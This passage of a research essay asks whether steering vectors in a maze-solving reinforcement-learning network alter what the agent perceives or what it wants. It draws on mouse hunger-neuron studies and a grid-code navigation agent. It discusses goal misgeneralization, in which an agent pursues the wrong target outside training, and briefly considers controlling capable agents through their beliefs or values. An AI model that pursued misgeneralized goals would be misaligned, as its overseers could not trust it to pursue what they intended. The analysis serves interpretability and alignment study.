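Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory Detection of Food Rapidly Modulates Arcuate Feeding Circuits*, found that AgRP neurons become less active when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has eaten any. The size of the drop depends on how palatable the food is and how well nourished the mouse is. Betley and colleagues saw the same thing in individual neurons, using a tiny microscope on the mouse's head. Activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons when hungry mice received food. A pellet that the mice could see but not reach lowered activity almost as much as a meal did. A wooden block also lowered it, but activity recovered once the mouse touched the block. After the researchers had repeatedly paired a brief sound and light with food, those cues alone lowered activity too.

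Later work has begun to trace how information about food reaches these neurons. In *Olfactory inputs to appetite neurons in the hypothalamus*, Kuang, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons receive indirect input from several brain areas that process smell.

So a signal can respond to perception and still be motivational. Checking whether a number inside the maze network changes when cheese comes into view is therefore only a rough way to tell whether it is a credence or a weight on cheese. Hunger neurons are most active when food is lacking, and switching them on makes a mouse look for food. Together, these results count against the neurons being part of how the mouse perceives food. A researcher who tested only whether their activity carried information about food would find that it did, and might draw the opposite conclusion.

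The discovery also made it less clear which behaviour the neurons control. Zachary Knight, who worked on the study by Chen and colleagues, argued in a UCSF announcement (2015) that the circuit mainly controls finding food rather than eating it. He said a drug acting on it might change "the decision to go to the grocery store" but not whether someone takes another bite.

Stimulating AgRP neurons makes mice eat, even though these neurons are normally quiet during a meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) proposes that the neurons send a long-lasting signal that keeps promoting eating after they go quiet. If so, someone who recorded only from these neurons during a meal could wrongly conclude that the mouse was no longer hungry.

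### What mice learn from artificial hunger

Artificial stimulation can keep a mouse's AgRP neurons highly active while it eats, which rarely happens naturally. Betley and colleagues used this to study how the neurons motivate behaviour. The neurons' activity might make food more rewarding, or it might be unpleasant, so that animals learn to value whatever reduces it.

They trained two groups of mice to press a lever for food, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. One group was short of food during the tests. The other was well fed, but the researchers used light to keep its AgRP neurons active throughout each two-hour session, including the 80 minutes after the food and levers were gone, so eating could not switch the neurons off. These mice should have kept pressing if the neurons' activity mainly made food more rewarding, but gradually stopped if pressing depended on relief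 from an unpleasant state.

In the first session, the two groups pressed about equally often. Over 15 sessions, the food-restricted mice kept pressing at a steady rate, while the stimulated mice slowed until they pressed little more than they did without stimulation. The same schedule of stimulation did not reduce how much mice ate when food was freely available, so the stimulation still made them eat, but they had become less willing to work for food.

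Other experiments supported the idea that AgRP neuron activity is unpleasant. Betley and colleagues let well-fed mice eat two flavoured gels with no nutritional value, and activated the neurons while the mice ate one of them. The mice later liked that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour, or a side of a chamber, that was paired with quietening the neurons. Quietening them did not change which side well-fed mice preferred, presumably because these mice had little hunger to relieve.

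Betley and colleagues could not train mice to press a lever or poke a sensor to switch off the stimulation of their AgRP neurons, nor could they train hungry mice to do either to silence the neurons directly. If a mouse's real goal were to quieten these neurons, and food were only a means to that end, it should have learned at least one of these tasks. It seems that a drop in the neurons' activity can teach a mouse to prefer flavours and places without being an outcome that the mouse will work for.

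Researchers also disagree about whether relief is the whole explanation. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) attributes feeding to positive reinforcement, whereas Betley and colleagues emphasise the unpleasantness of the signal, although they expect both kinds of reinforcement to operate in a hungry animal. This disagreement is about how hunger motivates and does not affect the evidence that stimulation makes mice pursue food. Hunger also fits more than one of the theories of desire described earlier. It leads to actions likely to get food, as the action-based account requires, and it affects what the animal learns to like, which is closer to what the learning-based theory describes.

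Most steering experiments leave the weights fixed, so they resemble only the first session with the lever, when artificial and natural hunger looked the same.

### An agent with a position code and a goal code

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, built an agent that represents its own position and its destination in the same kind of code. This makes its belief about where it is easy to compare with its goal, which is seldom the case in brains.

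The code imitates grid cells, which are neurons that become active at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. Each grid cell is active in many places, so one cell is little help in locating the animal, but the activity of a whole population is enough to determine where it is (DeepMind, 2018). Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position, mostly from signals about its own movement, and found that units resembling grid cells emerged.

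A second network chose the agent's actions. Its inputs included what the agent could see, the grid code for its current position, and a stored copy of the grid code from the last time it reached the goal. Until the agent found the goal in an episode, this last input was all zeros. One test used a simulated square arena, 2.5 metres on each side, with an unmarked goal. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it reappeared somewhere else and had to find its way back.

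The researchers then replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random place in the arena. The agent went directly to that place and circled there, although there was nothing to find.

Other results suggest that the agent compared the two codes to work out a route. The researchers could decode both the distance and the direction to the goal from the activations of the network that chose the agent's actions. An agent trained without the goal code did no better than a standard agent with no grid code. When the researchers silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the original agent's goal code, its average score was 126, compared with 153 when they silenced a random quarter. Silencing the most grid-like units also made the distance to the goal harder to decode. The agents had trained with incomplete goal codes, which may explain why silencing units did not do more harm.

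### What a false position code would do

A simplified agent shows what would happen if someone altered the position code instead. This agent reads a location from each code as a pair of coordinates, in metres east and north. It subtracts its position from the goal and moves in the resulting direction, or circles if the difference is zero. It ignores what it sees along the way, though the real agent might not.

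The agent starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the real goal is at (2, 1.5), so the difference is (1.5, 1). A researcher can now make three edits:

| Edit | Difference at the start | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 1) | Goes to the goal at (2, 1.5) |
| Set the goal code to (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | Goes to (2, 1) and circles |
| Keep the position code 0.5 m too far north | (1.5, 0.5) | Goes to (2, 1) and circles |
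| Freeze the position code at (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | Passes through (2, 1) and hits the east wall |

The middle two edits produce exactly the same route. The agent chooses its direction using only the difference between the goal code and the position code, and moving the goal code half a metre south changes that difference in the same way as moving the position code half a metre north. A researcher who knew only that the agent had gone to (2, 1) and circled could not tell whether it was mistaken about where it was or was heading for a new target.

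If the position code is frozen, the agent keeps going until it reaches a wall, because the difference between the position and goal codes never shrinks as it moves. An agent with a frozen goal code can still arrive, since a goal normally stays put while the agent moves.

The first two edits would also have different effects if the agent found the real goal by chance at (2, 1.5). An agent whose position code was half a metre too far north would store (2, 2) as the new goal. On its next trip, the same error would affect both codes and cancel out. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the agent would subtract (0.5, 1) from (2, 2), get the correct difference of (1.5, 1) and go straight to the real goal. But if the researcher kept moving the goal code half a metre south, the agent would store the correct location and still end up half a metre south of it on every trip.

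These predictions rely on knowing how the agent uses the two codes, which we could not learn from the codes alone. If the agent is standing at the goal, its position code and its goal code can be the same list of numbers. A probe that can read a location from one could read it from the other, and both would pass Harding's test for use, since editing either would change where the agent goes. Yet the agent uses the position code as a record of where it is and the goal code to set where it goes. Chalmers's thermostat has the same structure, with a reading and a setting that are both temperatures.

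Whether a state works as a belief or a goal depends on its functional role, not its format. In the arena, the position code resembles a belief because it changes as the agent moves, and the network that produces it uses vision to correct its errors. The goal code stays the same while the agent moves to reduce its distance from the target.

### Is the goal code a desire?

Within the agent as a whole, the goal code is less like a desire. It records where the agent last found the goal, and finding the goal somewhere else replaces that record, so it seems more like a belief about where the reward is. Banino and colleagues compare the agent's circling to that of rodents that have learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. When experimenters remove the platform, the rodents circle the place where it used to be. The natural explanation is that they still want to get out of the water and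 are wrong about where the platform is.

The agent kept circling when it found nothing, but this is little evidence about whether the stored code is more like a belief or a desire. On Smith's causal account, a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it and a desire tends to persist. Because the engineers built the agent's memory to change the code only when the agent reaches the goal, the code would have persisted through a failed search either way.

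Both descriptions can be right because the code sets the target within the navigation process, while in the agent as a whole it indicates where reward is likely to be. Training has shaped the network's weights so that the agent goes there. The experiment shows that changing the code changes the agent's destination, but not that the agent now has a goal other than the reward it was trained to collect.

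## The cheese vector in a maze-solving network

The network that Mini and colleagues steered has no separate inputs for position and destination. It learned to solve mazes from pictures and a reward, and researchers had to work out afterwards what its internal signals did. Their follow-up experiments count against their first idea, which was that the cheese vector carried a motive.

### A network that goes to the cheese only some of the time

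Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong thing. The agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner.

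Mini and colleagues trained 15 such networks, each with 15 convolutional layers. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer before, and the same weights apply to every patch. The first network was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, the second with the cheese placed at random within the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. They mostly studied the fifth network, which was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. Training ran for 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes, and an episode ended when the mouse reached the cheese.

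At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses whether to move in one of four directions or stay put. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse comes to a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues call this fork the decision square.

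The researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the 5×5 training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and otherwise mostly headed for the top right. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the top-right corner, few steps from the decision square, and close to that square in a straight line. Using these three distances, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

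Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. But distance could also matter because the network represents faraway cheese more weakly. The original study, by Langosco and colleagues, leaves the same ambiguity. They open with an agent that might not *recognise* a coin in an unfamiliar position and so goes to the wrong place, which sounds more like a failure of perception than a change of aim. They use "goal" for a pattern of behaviour, and they acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour they saw.

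### Making and subtracting the vector

Mini and colleagues made a cheese vector for a maze and steered with it as follows:

1. With the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in the picture, run the network and record the activations at a layer about halfway through.
2. Erase the cheese from the picture, change nothing else, and record the activations at the same layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the cheese vector.
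4. Put the cheese back and let the mouse move. At every step, subtract the vector from the activations at that layer and let the later layers choose the action.

On the starting square, this is just a roundabout way of erasing the cheese. If A stands for the activations, then

A(cheese, start) − [A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)] = A(no cheese, start)

But the researchers used the same vector on every other square too. On another square *s*, the subtraction gives

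A(cheese, *s*) − A(cheese, start) + A(no cheese, start)

This equals A(no cheese, *s*) only if the cheese makes the same difference to the activations wherever the mouse is.

A made-up unit shows how that can fail. Suppose the unit starts from −1, adds 2 if there is cheese in its patch of the picture and 1 if the mouse is there, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. While the mouse is elsewhere, the unit outputs 1 with cheese and 0 without, so its entry in the cheese vector is 1. Once the mouse enters the patch, the unit outputs 2 with cheese and 0 without. Subtracting the entry from 2 then leaves 1 instead of the 0 that the unit outputs without cheese.

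The trace appears only because the unit's patch contains both the cheese and the mouse. If no unit's patch contains both, whether the mouse is at the start or on its current square, subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as erasing the cheese. The patches at this layer are more than half as wide as the picture, so the effects are guaranteed to match only when both mouse positions are far from the cheese. When either is closer, experiments are needed to tell whether the effects match.

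### What the vector did

Mini and colleagues tried the subtraction in 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, and the probabilities of other actions barely changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of going to the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

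The researchers worried that subtracting the cheese vector might simply damage the network, so they tried replacing it with random numbers of similar size. The mouse no longer followed a coherent route, though it still navigated competently when they subtracted the cheese vector. This control is useful but easy to pass, because random numbers probably push the activations much further from what the network normally produces than a difference between two ordinary runs does.

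As a stricter control, the researchers took the cheese vector from one maze and subtracted it in another. This had no effect when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but it worked when the cheese was in the same place, even though the walls differed in layout and colour. It also worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, then tried the method on the other 14 networks. Before seeing the results, Turner estimated an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on nearly all of them. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the 2×2 network goes out of its way too rarely to give a clear result.

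### Losing the motive or losing sight of the cheese

The researchers first hypothesized that the vector carried a "global cheese motivation". If so, subtracting it should make the mouse less interested in cheese anywhere, and adding it should make the mouse more interested. But the vector did nothing when the cheese was in a different place, and adding it had almost no effect.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested instead that the vector changed the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would make the later layers respond as if there were no cheese there. This hypothesis predicts that a vector will work in any maze with cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like, and the researchers found that it did. As in the experiments on monkeys, an effect that depends on location suggests a change in perception.

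If the vector hides the cheese from the mouse, the mouse should behave as it does when there is no cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the two conditions square by square. The mouse's choices were practically identical in two of the mazes they show, but not in a third. The researchers say such exceptions are few, though they give examples rather than a count. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important part of what the vector does but "not the whole story".

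We may not need a motive to explain the exception. That maze is only five squares wide, so the mouse is never far from the cheese, and many units' patches contain both. Subtracting the vector is least likely to match erasing the cheese under these conditions. The mouse could behave differently because a distorted trace of the cheese remains, rather than because its interest in cheese has changed.

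A more serious alternative explanation, raised earlier, is that the network only stores how attractive each square is. Subtracting the vector would then make one square less attractive, which would explain why the vector works only for cheese in one place and why the mouse then acts as if that place were empty.

One of Turner's results fits this idea slightly better than the idea that the mouse can't see the cheese. When Turner subtracted the vector in the 14×14 network, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese. A mouse that couldn't see the cheese should be indifferent to it, but a mouse should avoid a square with negative appeal. However, Turner suspected that the coefficient was too large for this network. Subtracting too much could also produce an off-distribution activation, with less sign of cheese than any real empty square gives, and the effect on later layers is hard to predict.

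Other evidence favours the view that the vector records the cheese's location rather than its appeal. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of the layer's 128 channels (grids of units that together form a rough map of the picture) follow the cheese as it moves around the maze. If these channels recorded appeal, we would expect a much weaker signal when the cheese was somewhere the mouse tends to ignore it. The published examples show no obvious sign of this, but the researchers did not measure it. Later layers could also work out a square's appeal from the cheese's location and its distance from the corner.

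The command reading fits the evidence less well than either of these ideas. A fixed push towards one action, such as "go right", would run the mouse into walls when the corridor turned. The steered mouse followed the corridors to the top right, and the same vector worked in a maze with different walls, where the route required different moves.

### Why adding the vector did so little

Adding the vector failed to make the mouse more likely to take the cheese path, but this is weaker evidence against a motive than it seems. The mouse already chose that path with a median probability of 0.81, so the vector may have increased its motivation when the probability had little room to rise.

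The logistic function from the earlier examples gives a rough way to check. A probability of 0.81 corresponds to a value of 1.45 inside σ, and 0.03 corresponds to −3.48, so subtracting the vector lowered the value by about 4.9. Suppose that adding it raised the value by the same amount. The expected results would be:

| Probability of the cheese path before | Expected probability after adding |
|---|---|
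| 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.81 | 0.998 |

At the median, the probability of not taking the cheese path should have dropped from 19% to about 0.2%. Half of the mazes started at or below the median probability of 0.81 for taking that path, and some had much more room to rise. Mini and colleagues saw almost no change across the 100 mazes, so a ceiling on the probability of choosing the cheese does not explain the result.

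The calculation assumes that adding the vector works as well as subtracting it, which may not be true of a network. For example, a unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative can respond to an increase but not to a decrease. Motivation could also have a maximum. So the result is stronger evidence against a simple, adjustable motive for cheese than against a motive that was already at its maximum.

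A simpler explanation is that subtracting the vector stops the later layers from detecting the cheese. Adding it would then do little, because the cheese was already in plain view and the extra signal gave those layers no new information. If so, adding the vector should have the most effect when there is no cheese in the maze. Some of the team's other experiments, which set single activations by hand, come close to testing this.

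The asymmetry also does not always hold. In the 6×6 network, Turner found one maze where adding the vector made the mouse more likely to seek cheese, though the two networks otherwise responded to the vector in much the same way. Perhaps the 6×6 network did not fully detect the cheese in that maze, or perhaps its motivation to seek cheese could still increase. One maze is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the result weakens any general conclusion drawn from the lack of an effect in the 5×5 network.

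### Trying the subtraction at other layers

A commenter on Mini and colleagues' original blog post was "pretty sure" that the agent "stops seeing the cheese", and proposed a test. Doing the subtraction on the picture's pixels would erase the cheese. The commenter expected much the same at later layers, while the network was still decoding the picture. The layer where the subtraction stopped working would then show where the network had started to plan its moves.

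Turner had tried the subtraction at all the available layers and kept the one that looked interesting. In the comments on Turner's follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023), the researcher who had compared the layers recalled that only that layer gave good results, and thought the vector "doesn't really work at other layers", but had not checked recently.

If that recollection is right, it contradicts the reader's prediction that the method would work almost anywhere. But it is hard to reconcile with the network's architecture. Units in early layers have smaller patches, so fewer of them cover both the mouse and the cheese. Subtracting the vector at an early layer that carries all the information forward must therefore have the same effect as erasing the cheese, on most squares of a large maze and whatever the network's goals are.

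The network's residual connections might explain some of the failures. They carry a copy of the activations past a pair of layers and add it back afterwards. If a researcher subtracts the vector between those two layers, the copy still contains information about the cheese. The method would then fail at that layer even though the network had not started planning.

Failure at a late layer would be ambiguous too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. The values in channel 121 of that layer tend to have a high total when the path to the cheese leads up, and the high values occur only around the mouse. A cheese vector computed with the mouse on its starting square would therefore change this channel mainly around that square and have little effect on it once the mouse had moved away.

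A researcher could avoid this problem by computing a new vector at every square the mouse reaches, but then subtracting the vector would always be equivalent to erasing the cheese, at any layer that carries all the information. With one fixed vector, the test can help show where the network starts to combine the cheese's position with the mouse's. That is some evidence about planning, since planning a route requires both positions. It does not show whether the vector carries a belief about the cheese or a desire for it, because a planner needs both.

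The same study suggests that a vector from the last convolutional layer might fit the command reading better. In unfamiliar mazes where channel 121 had a high total, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but it usually missed the cheese. The channel seems to favour going up whether the path leads to the cheese or to the corner. In a separate test with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, altering the channel raised the proportion of mazes where the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Editing this layer seems to change the network's tendency to take a particular action, so a cheese vector's effect may depend on which layer it comes from.

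### Why the researchers still speak of goals

Mini and colleagues adopted the loss-of-sight hypothesis but kept the language of goals. In an appendix to their paper, they write that subtracting the vector "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location", while in the main text they present it as one of several "goal-modifying" vectors. In a later comment on the blog post, Turner called it the "cheese-hiding vector".

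One of their reasons comes from the mouse's behaviour. In the comments on the original post, one of the researchers argued that the network must have learned several goals, which become active in different situations, and not only to go to the top-right 5×5 squares, where the cheese had been. Going there does not earn a reward unless the mouse then finds the cheese. The idea that an agent has several such goals is central to shard theory, the view of how agents form values that inspired the project.

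That is a reasonable argument about the network as a whole, but it does not show that the cheese vector encodes one of those goals. The loss-of-sight hypothesis also assumes something like a goal of reaching cheese, since hiding the cheese redirects only an agent that would otherwise have gone to it. For example, the network trained with cheese only in the corner does not tend to seek cheese, so the vector had nothing to suppress.

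Another reason is about what "motivation" means. A different reader asked why the researchers treated one of the channels that follow the cheese as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One researcher replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, changing where the mouse believes the cheese is also changes its motivation. The researcher added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation on their own.

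The last point is true, but it does not remove the distinction between beliefs and desires. The thermostat's sensor and dial are both made of simple parts but do different jobs. The definition is also so broad that an early layer that detects yellow pixels would count as part of the motivation.

Turner offers an analogy that has the same difficulty. In it, we record someone's brain activity while they watch television and smell a donut, then subtract their activity while they watch television without the smell. Turner supposes that adding this "donut vector" later, when the person is at work, would make them want to eat more donuts. It might, but the two recordings differ in what the person smells, so the vector might first make them smell a donut that isn't there, and any new desire could be an ordinary response to that smell.

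Grietzer speaks of motivation for a reason more specific to this network. Several channels record where the cheese is, but they seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer therefore describes each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. This description separates perception from motivation and treats the channels as part of perception. A vector that closes the gates would stop the mouse from seeking the cheese without changing the computations behind them.

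The reader who had asked about belief thought the distinction would matter more for capable agents. Redirecting an agent by changing its beliefs requires predicting how it will act on them. That is easy for a mouse that goes to cheese, but it is much harder to work out which false belief would make a sophisticated planner put the red balls in the blue basket. Changing the agent's values might give more dependable control. The researcher replied that the main aim of the work was to understand how training produces motivations, not to control agents in this way.

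## Sending the same network to places without cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector only removes a destination, but Mini and colleagues also found ways to give the mouse new ones. They could send it to an empty square by editing the channels that track the cheese's location, and draw it into the top-right corner by adding a vector made from a change in the walls. This looks more like giving the mouse a goal, though the mouse would also go to an empty square if the network registered cheese there.

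### Swapping in activations from another maze

Each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels is a 16×16 grid that covers the whole picture. In channel 55, the activations are around 0.6 where the cheese is and slightly negative elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the eleven channels affect the mouse's choices only by passing on the cheese's location, and they tested this by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls, then replaced the eleven channels' activations in the first maze with those from the second. They left the other 117 channels unchanged.

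If the researchers were right, swapping in activations from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place, the mouse should act as if its own cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

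The 40% could be this low even if the hypothesis is correct. The new location may lie down the same path as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the mouse would ignore real cheese. The other 117 channels may also carry some information about the real cheese. The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The researchers take it to mean that the channels also have a weak influence that doesn't depend on where the cheese is. It could also arise because mixing activations from two mazes creates combinations that the network never produces on its own, which is the problem with resampling that Grant and colleagues identified.

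Another measurement gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is larger than either figure for the random channels. The researchers suspect they picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's actions. They also point out that the average could reflect either many tiny changes or large changes at a few important squares. Most squares in a maze offer only one sensible way forward, so the results at decision squares are probably a better guide.

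The channels seem mostly to carry the cheese's location, and later layers use it. This comes close to meeting Harding's criteria for representing the location, but it leaves open whether the network treats it as where the cheese is or as where to go.

### Setting a single activation by hand

In a much cruder edit, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, sometimes ignoring the real cheese.

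To measure how well they could steer the network to places without cheese, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. Each square's score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. If a path takes two moves, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

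These scores are per move, so they make the steering look more reliable than it was. On a ten-move path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse walks straight to the target about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), and a score of 0.695 means about 2.6%. The mouse can still reach the target after pausing or taking a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count those routes.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, from which the researchers conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese besides the eleven channels. A mild edit to the eleven channels also worked better than a strong edit to one, so the edits worked better the more closely they resembled the network's normal response to cheese. This makes it less likely that the retargeting depends on the off-distribution activation that +5.5 produces.

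No edit worked equally well everywhere. The score fell as the target got further from the route between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner, although on average the edit improved the mouse's chances of reaching the target at every distance. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Mini and colleagues roughly estimated, without calculating, that the success rate would be 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

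### A new target or imaginary cheese

When Banino and colleagues replaced their agent's goal code, the agent went directly to the new place. If editing channel 55 gave the mouse a new target in the same way, we might expect it to go wherever the researchers chose. If the edit instead made the network register cheese that wasn't there, the mouse should ignore that cheese in places where it tends to ignore real cheese.

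The mouse behaved more as if the edit had added imaginary cheese than as if it had set a new target. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Similarly, resampling activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner drew the mouse to that spot, but when the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. If the edit did set a new target, and that target was too weak to compete with the corner, we would still need to explain why it was weakest in the same places where real cheese attracts the mouse least.

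The two ideas also differ in what they predict when the maze still contains real cheese. If the edit replaces the mouse's old target, the mouse should lose interest in the real cheese, but if it adds imaginary cheese, the mouse should act as if there were two pieces. The researchers also tried replacing all of channel 55 with a uniform −0.2, except for a single high value at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well as changing one activation did, but made the real cheese slightly less attractive, presumably because it erased the channel's record of that cheese. Changing one activation therefore seems to have preserved more of the real cheese's attraction.

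Watching what the mouse does when it arrives would not help distinguish a false record of cheese from a new target. The researchers hold the activation at its new value on every step, so neither could disappear when the mouse found the square empty.

A better test might use the network's other output, an estimate of future reward. If the edit makes the network represent cheese, this estimate should change roughly as it does when real cheese appears in the same place. If the edit changes only where the mouse is trying to go, the estimate should stay close to its value for a maze without cheese. However, the estimate might also change if the channels recorded how attractive each square is, so this test would not rule that out.

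### The case for a "motivational API"

Mini and colleagues nevertheless describe these edits as using the network's "internal motivational API". One reason is that when Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and its behaviour did not otherwise visibly change. The researchers thought they might have found part of its motivation to seek cheese.

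But the effect would be just as specific if the channel were purely perceptual, because the mouse has no obvious use for the cheese's location except to go there. Damaging the monkeys' MT specifically affected their judgments of motion, but that does not show that MT is a source of motivation.

Removing the channel would be more informative in an agent that used the cheese's location for two purposes. For instance, researchers could train a mouse to approach cheese in grey mazes and avoid it in green ones. Removing the channel should weaken both habits if it records the cheese's location, but only the approach if it encodes an attraction to cheese.

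"Motivational API" still fairly describes how the edits can be used. The researchers could redirect the mouse's cheese-seeking without knowing how the later layers plan a route. But they seem to have done so by supplying those layers with a location for cheese.

### A vector made from a change in the walls

The top-right vector is a better candidate for a goal, because its destination needs no cheese at all. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner. Turner used this to make a vector:

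1. Take a maze and make a copy with an extra corridor, so that the mouse can get further into the top-right corner.
2. Run the network on both versions with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese unmoved.
3. Subtract the activations for the original maze from those for the copy, at the same layer as for the cheese vector.

The copy needs a connected corridor. In Turner's experience, an isolated empty square in the corner is not enough.

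Turner then added the vector on every step in the original maze. In some mazes, the mouse went to the corner when it had previously stopped at a dead end well below the corner. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to take the path to the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to take that path. The effect was usually smaller in small mazes.

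The effect also depended on the size of the coefficient. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Larger coefficients sometimes made little further difference, but at 20 times the vector the mouse's choices became incoherent.

The vector often worked in other mazes. A vector from one large maze drew the mouse to the top-right corner of another. In a third maze, it seemed only to encourage going up and then right, and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. Turner also found that adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse both ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

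### An aim or an open route

Mini and colleagues suggest a desire reading, in which the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and the vector raises it. A reader of Turner's post proposed a world-model reading instead, in which the vector makes the network register an open path to the corner. On that reading, the mouse already values being further up and to the right, and now thinks it can get further.

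The reader illustrated this with a simple formula for what the mouse values. With an added weight *w* on position, it is

value = *w*(*x* + *y*) + 10 if the mouse gets the cheese

Here *x* and *y* are how far right and how far up the mouse ends up, and *w* is normally 1. Suppose that the furthest square the mouse can reach has *x* + *y* = 32. In maze A the cheese is at a square where *x* + *y* = 24, and in maze B at one where *x* + *y* = 20. The table gives the value of going to the cheese, then the value of going to the furthest square, and the mouse's choice:

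| Edit | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 or 32: cheese | 30 or 32: corner |
| Add an imaginary corridor to a square at 40 | 34 or 40: corner | 30 or 40: corner |
| Raise *w* to 1.5 | 46 or 48: corner | 40 or 48: corner |
| Remove a corridor that isn't there | 34 or 32: cheese | 30 or 32: corner |
| Lower *w* to 0.5 | 22 or 16: cheese | 20 or 16: cheese |

Making the mouse see an imaginary corridor and making it give more weight to the corner lead to the same choices. The two explanations predict different behavior when the researcher subtracts the vector in maze B, where there is no such corridor. If subtraction makes the mouse care less about the corner, it should turn to the cheese. If subtraction only removes a corridor from the mouse's view, its behavior should not change, because there is no corridor to remove. The real network's behavior matched the second prediction.

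This is not conclusive, because some units respond to an increase but not to a decrease. However, the unsteered mouse often heads for the corner, so its weight on the corner must be above zero and could still fall.

The way Turner made the vector provides stronger evidence for an open route. If A again stands for the activations, adding the vector when the mouse is on another square *s* of the same maze gives

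A(original, *s*) + [A(corridor, start) − A(original, start)]

This equals A(corridor, *s*) whenever the corridor changes the activations by the same amount whether the mouse is on *s* or at the start. As with the cheese vector, this must hold if no unit's patch contains both the mouse and the altered walls. So while the mouse is far from the corner of a large maze, adding the vector at full strength has exactly the same effect as drawing the corridor into the picture.

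The same reasoning makes it less surprising that the two vectors combine. A pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in each channel at this layer, so the top-right vector is zero except around the new corridor, and the cheese vector is zero except around the cheese. If these areas are far enough apart, using both vectors is like erasing the cheese and drawing the corridor in the same picture. Changes to what the mouse sees should combine at least as easily as changes to what it wants, although the researchers were surprised that the vectors did not interfere with each other.

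The walls near the corner may differ between mazes, so using the vector in a different maze is not equivalent to drawing a corridor. The successful transfers therefore need another explanation. Later layers might respond to any sign of open space in the corner, but a desire that doesn't depend on the walls would explain the transfers more simply.

However, such a desire does not easily explain one of the failures. When Turner took a vector from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse navigated competently to the centre. Small mazes appear in the middle of the network's input picture, surrounded by solid wall, so the top right of a small maze is near the centre of a large one. If the vector encoded a desire for the top-right corner of whatever maze the mouse is in, the mouse should have gone to the large maze's corner. It could well go to the centre if the vector instead records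 open space at one place in the picture.

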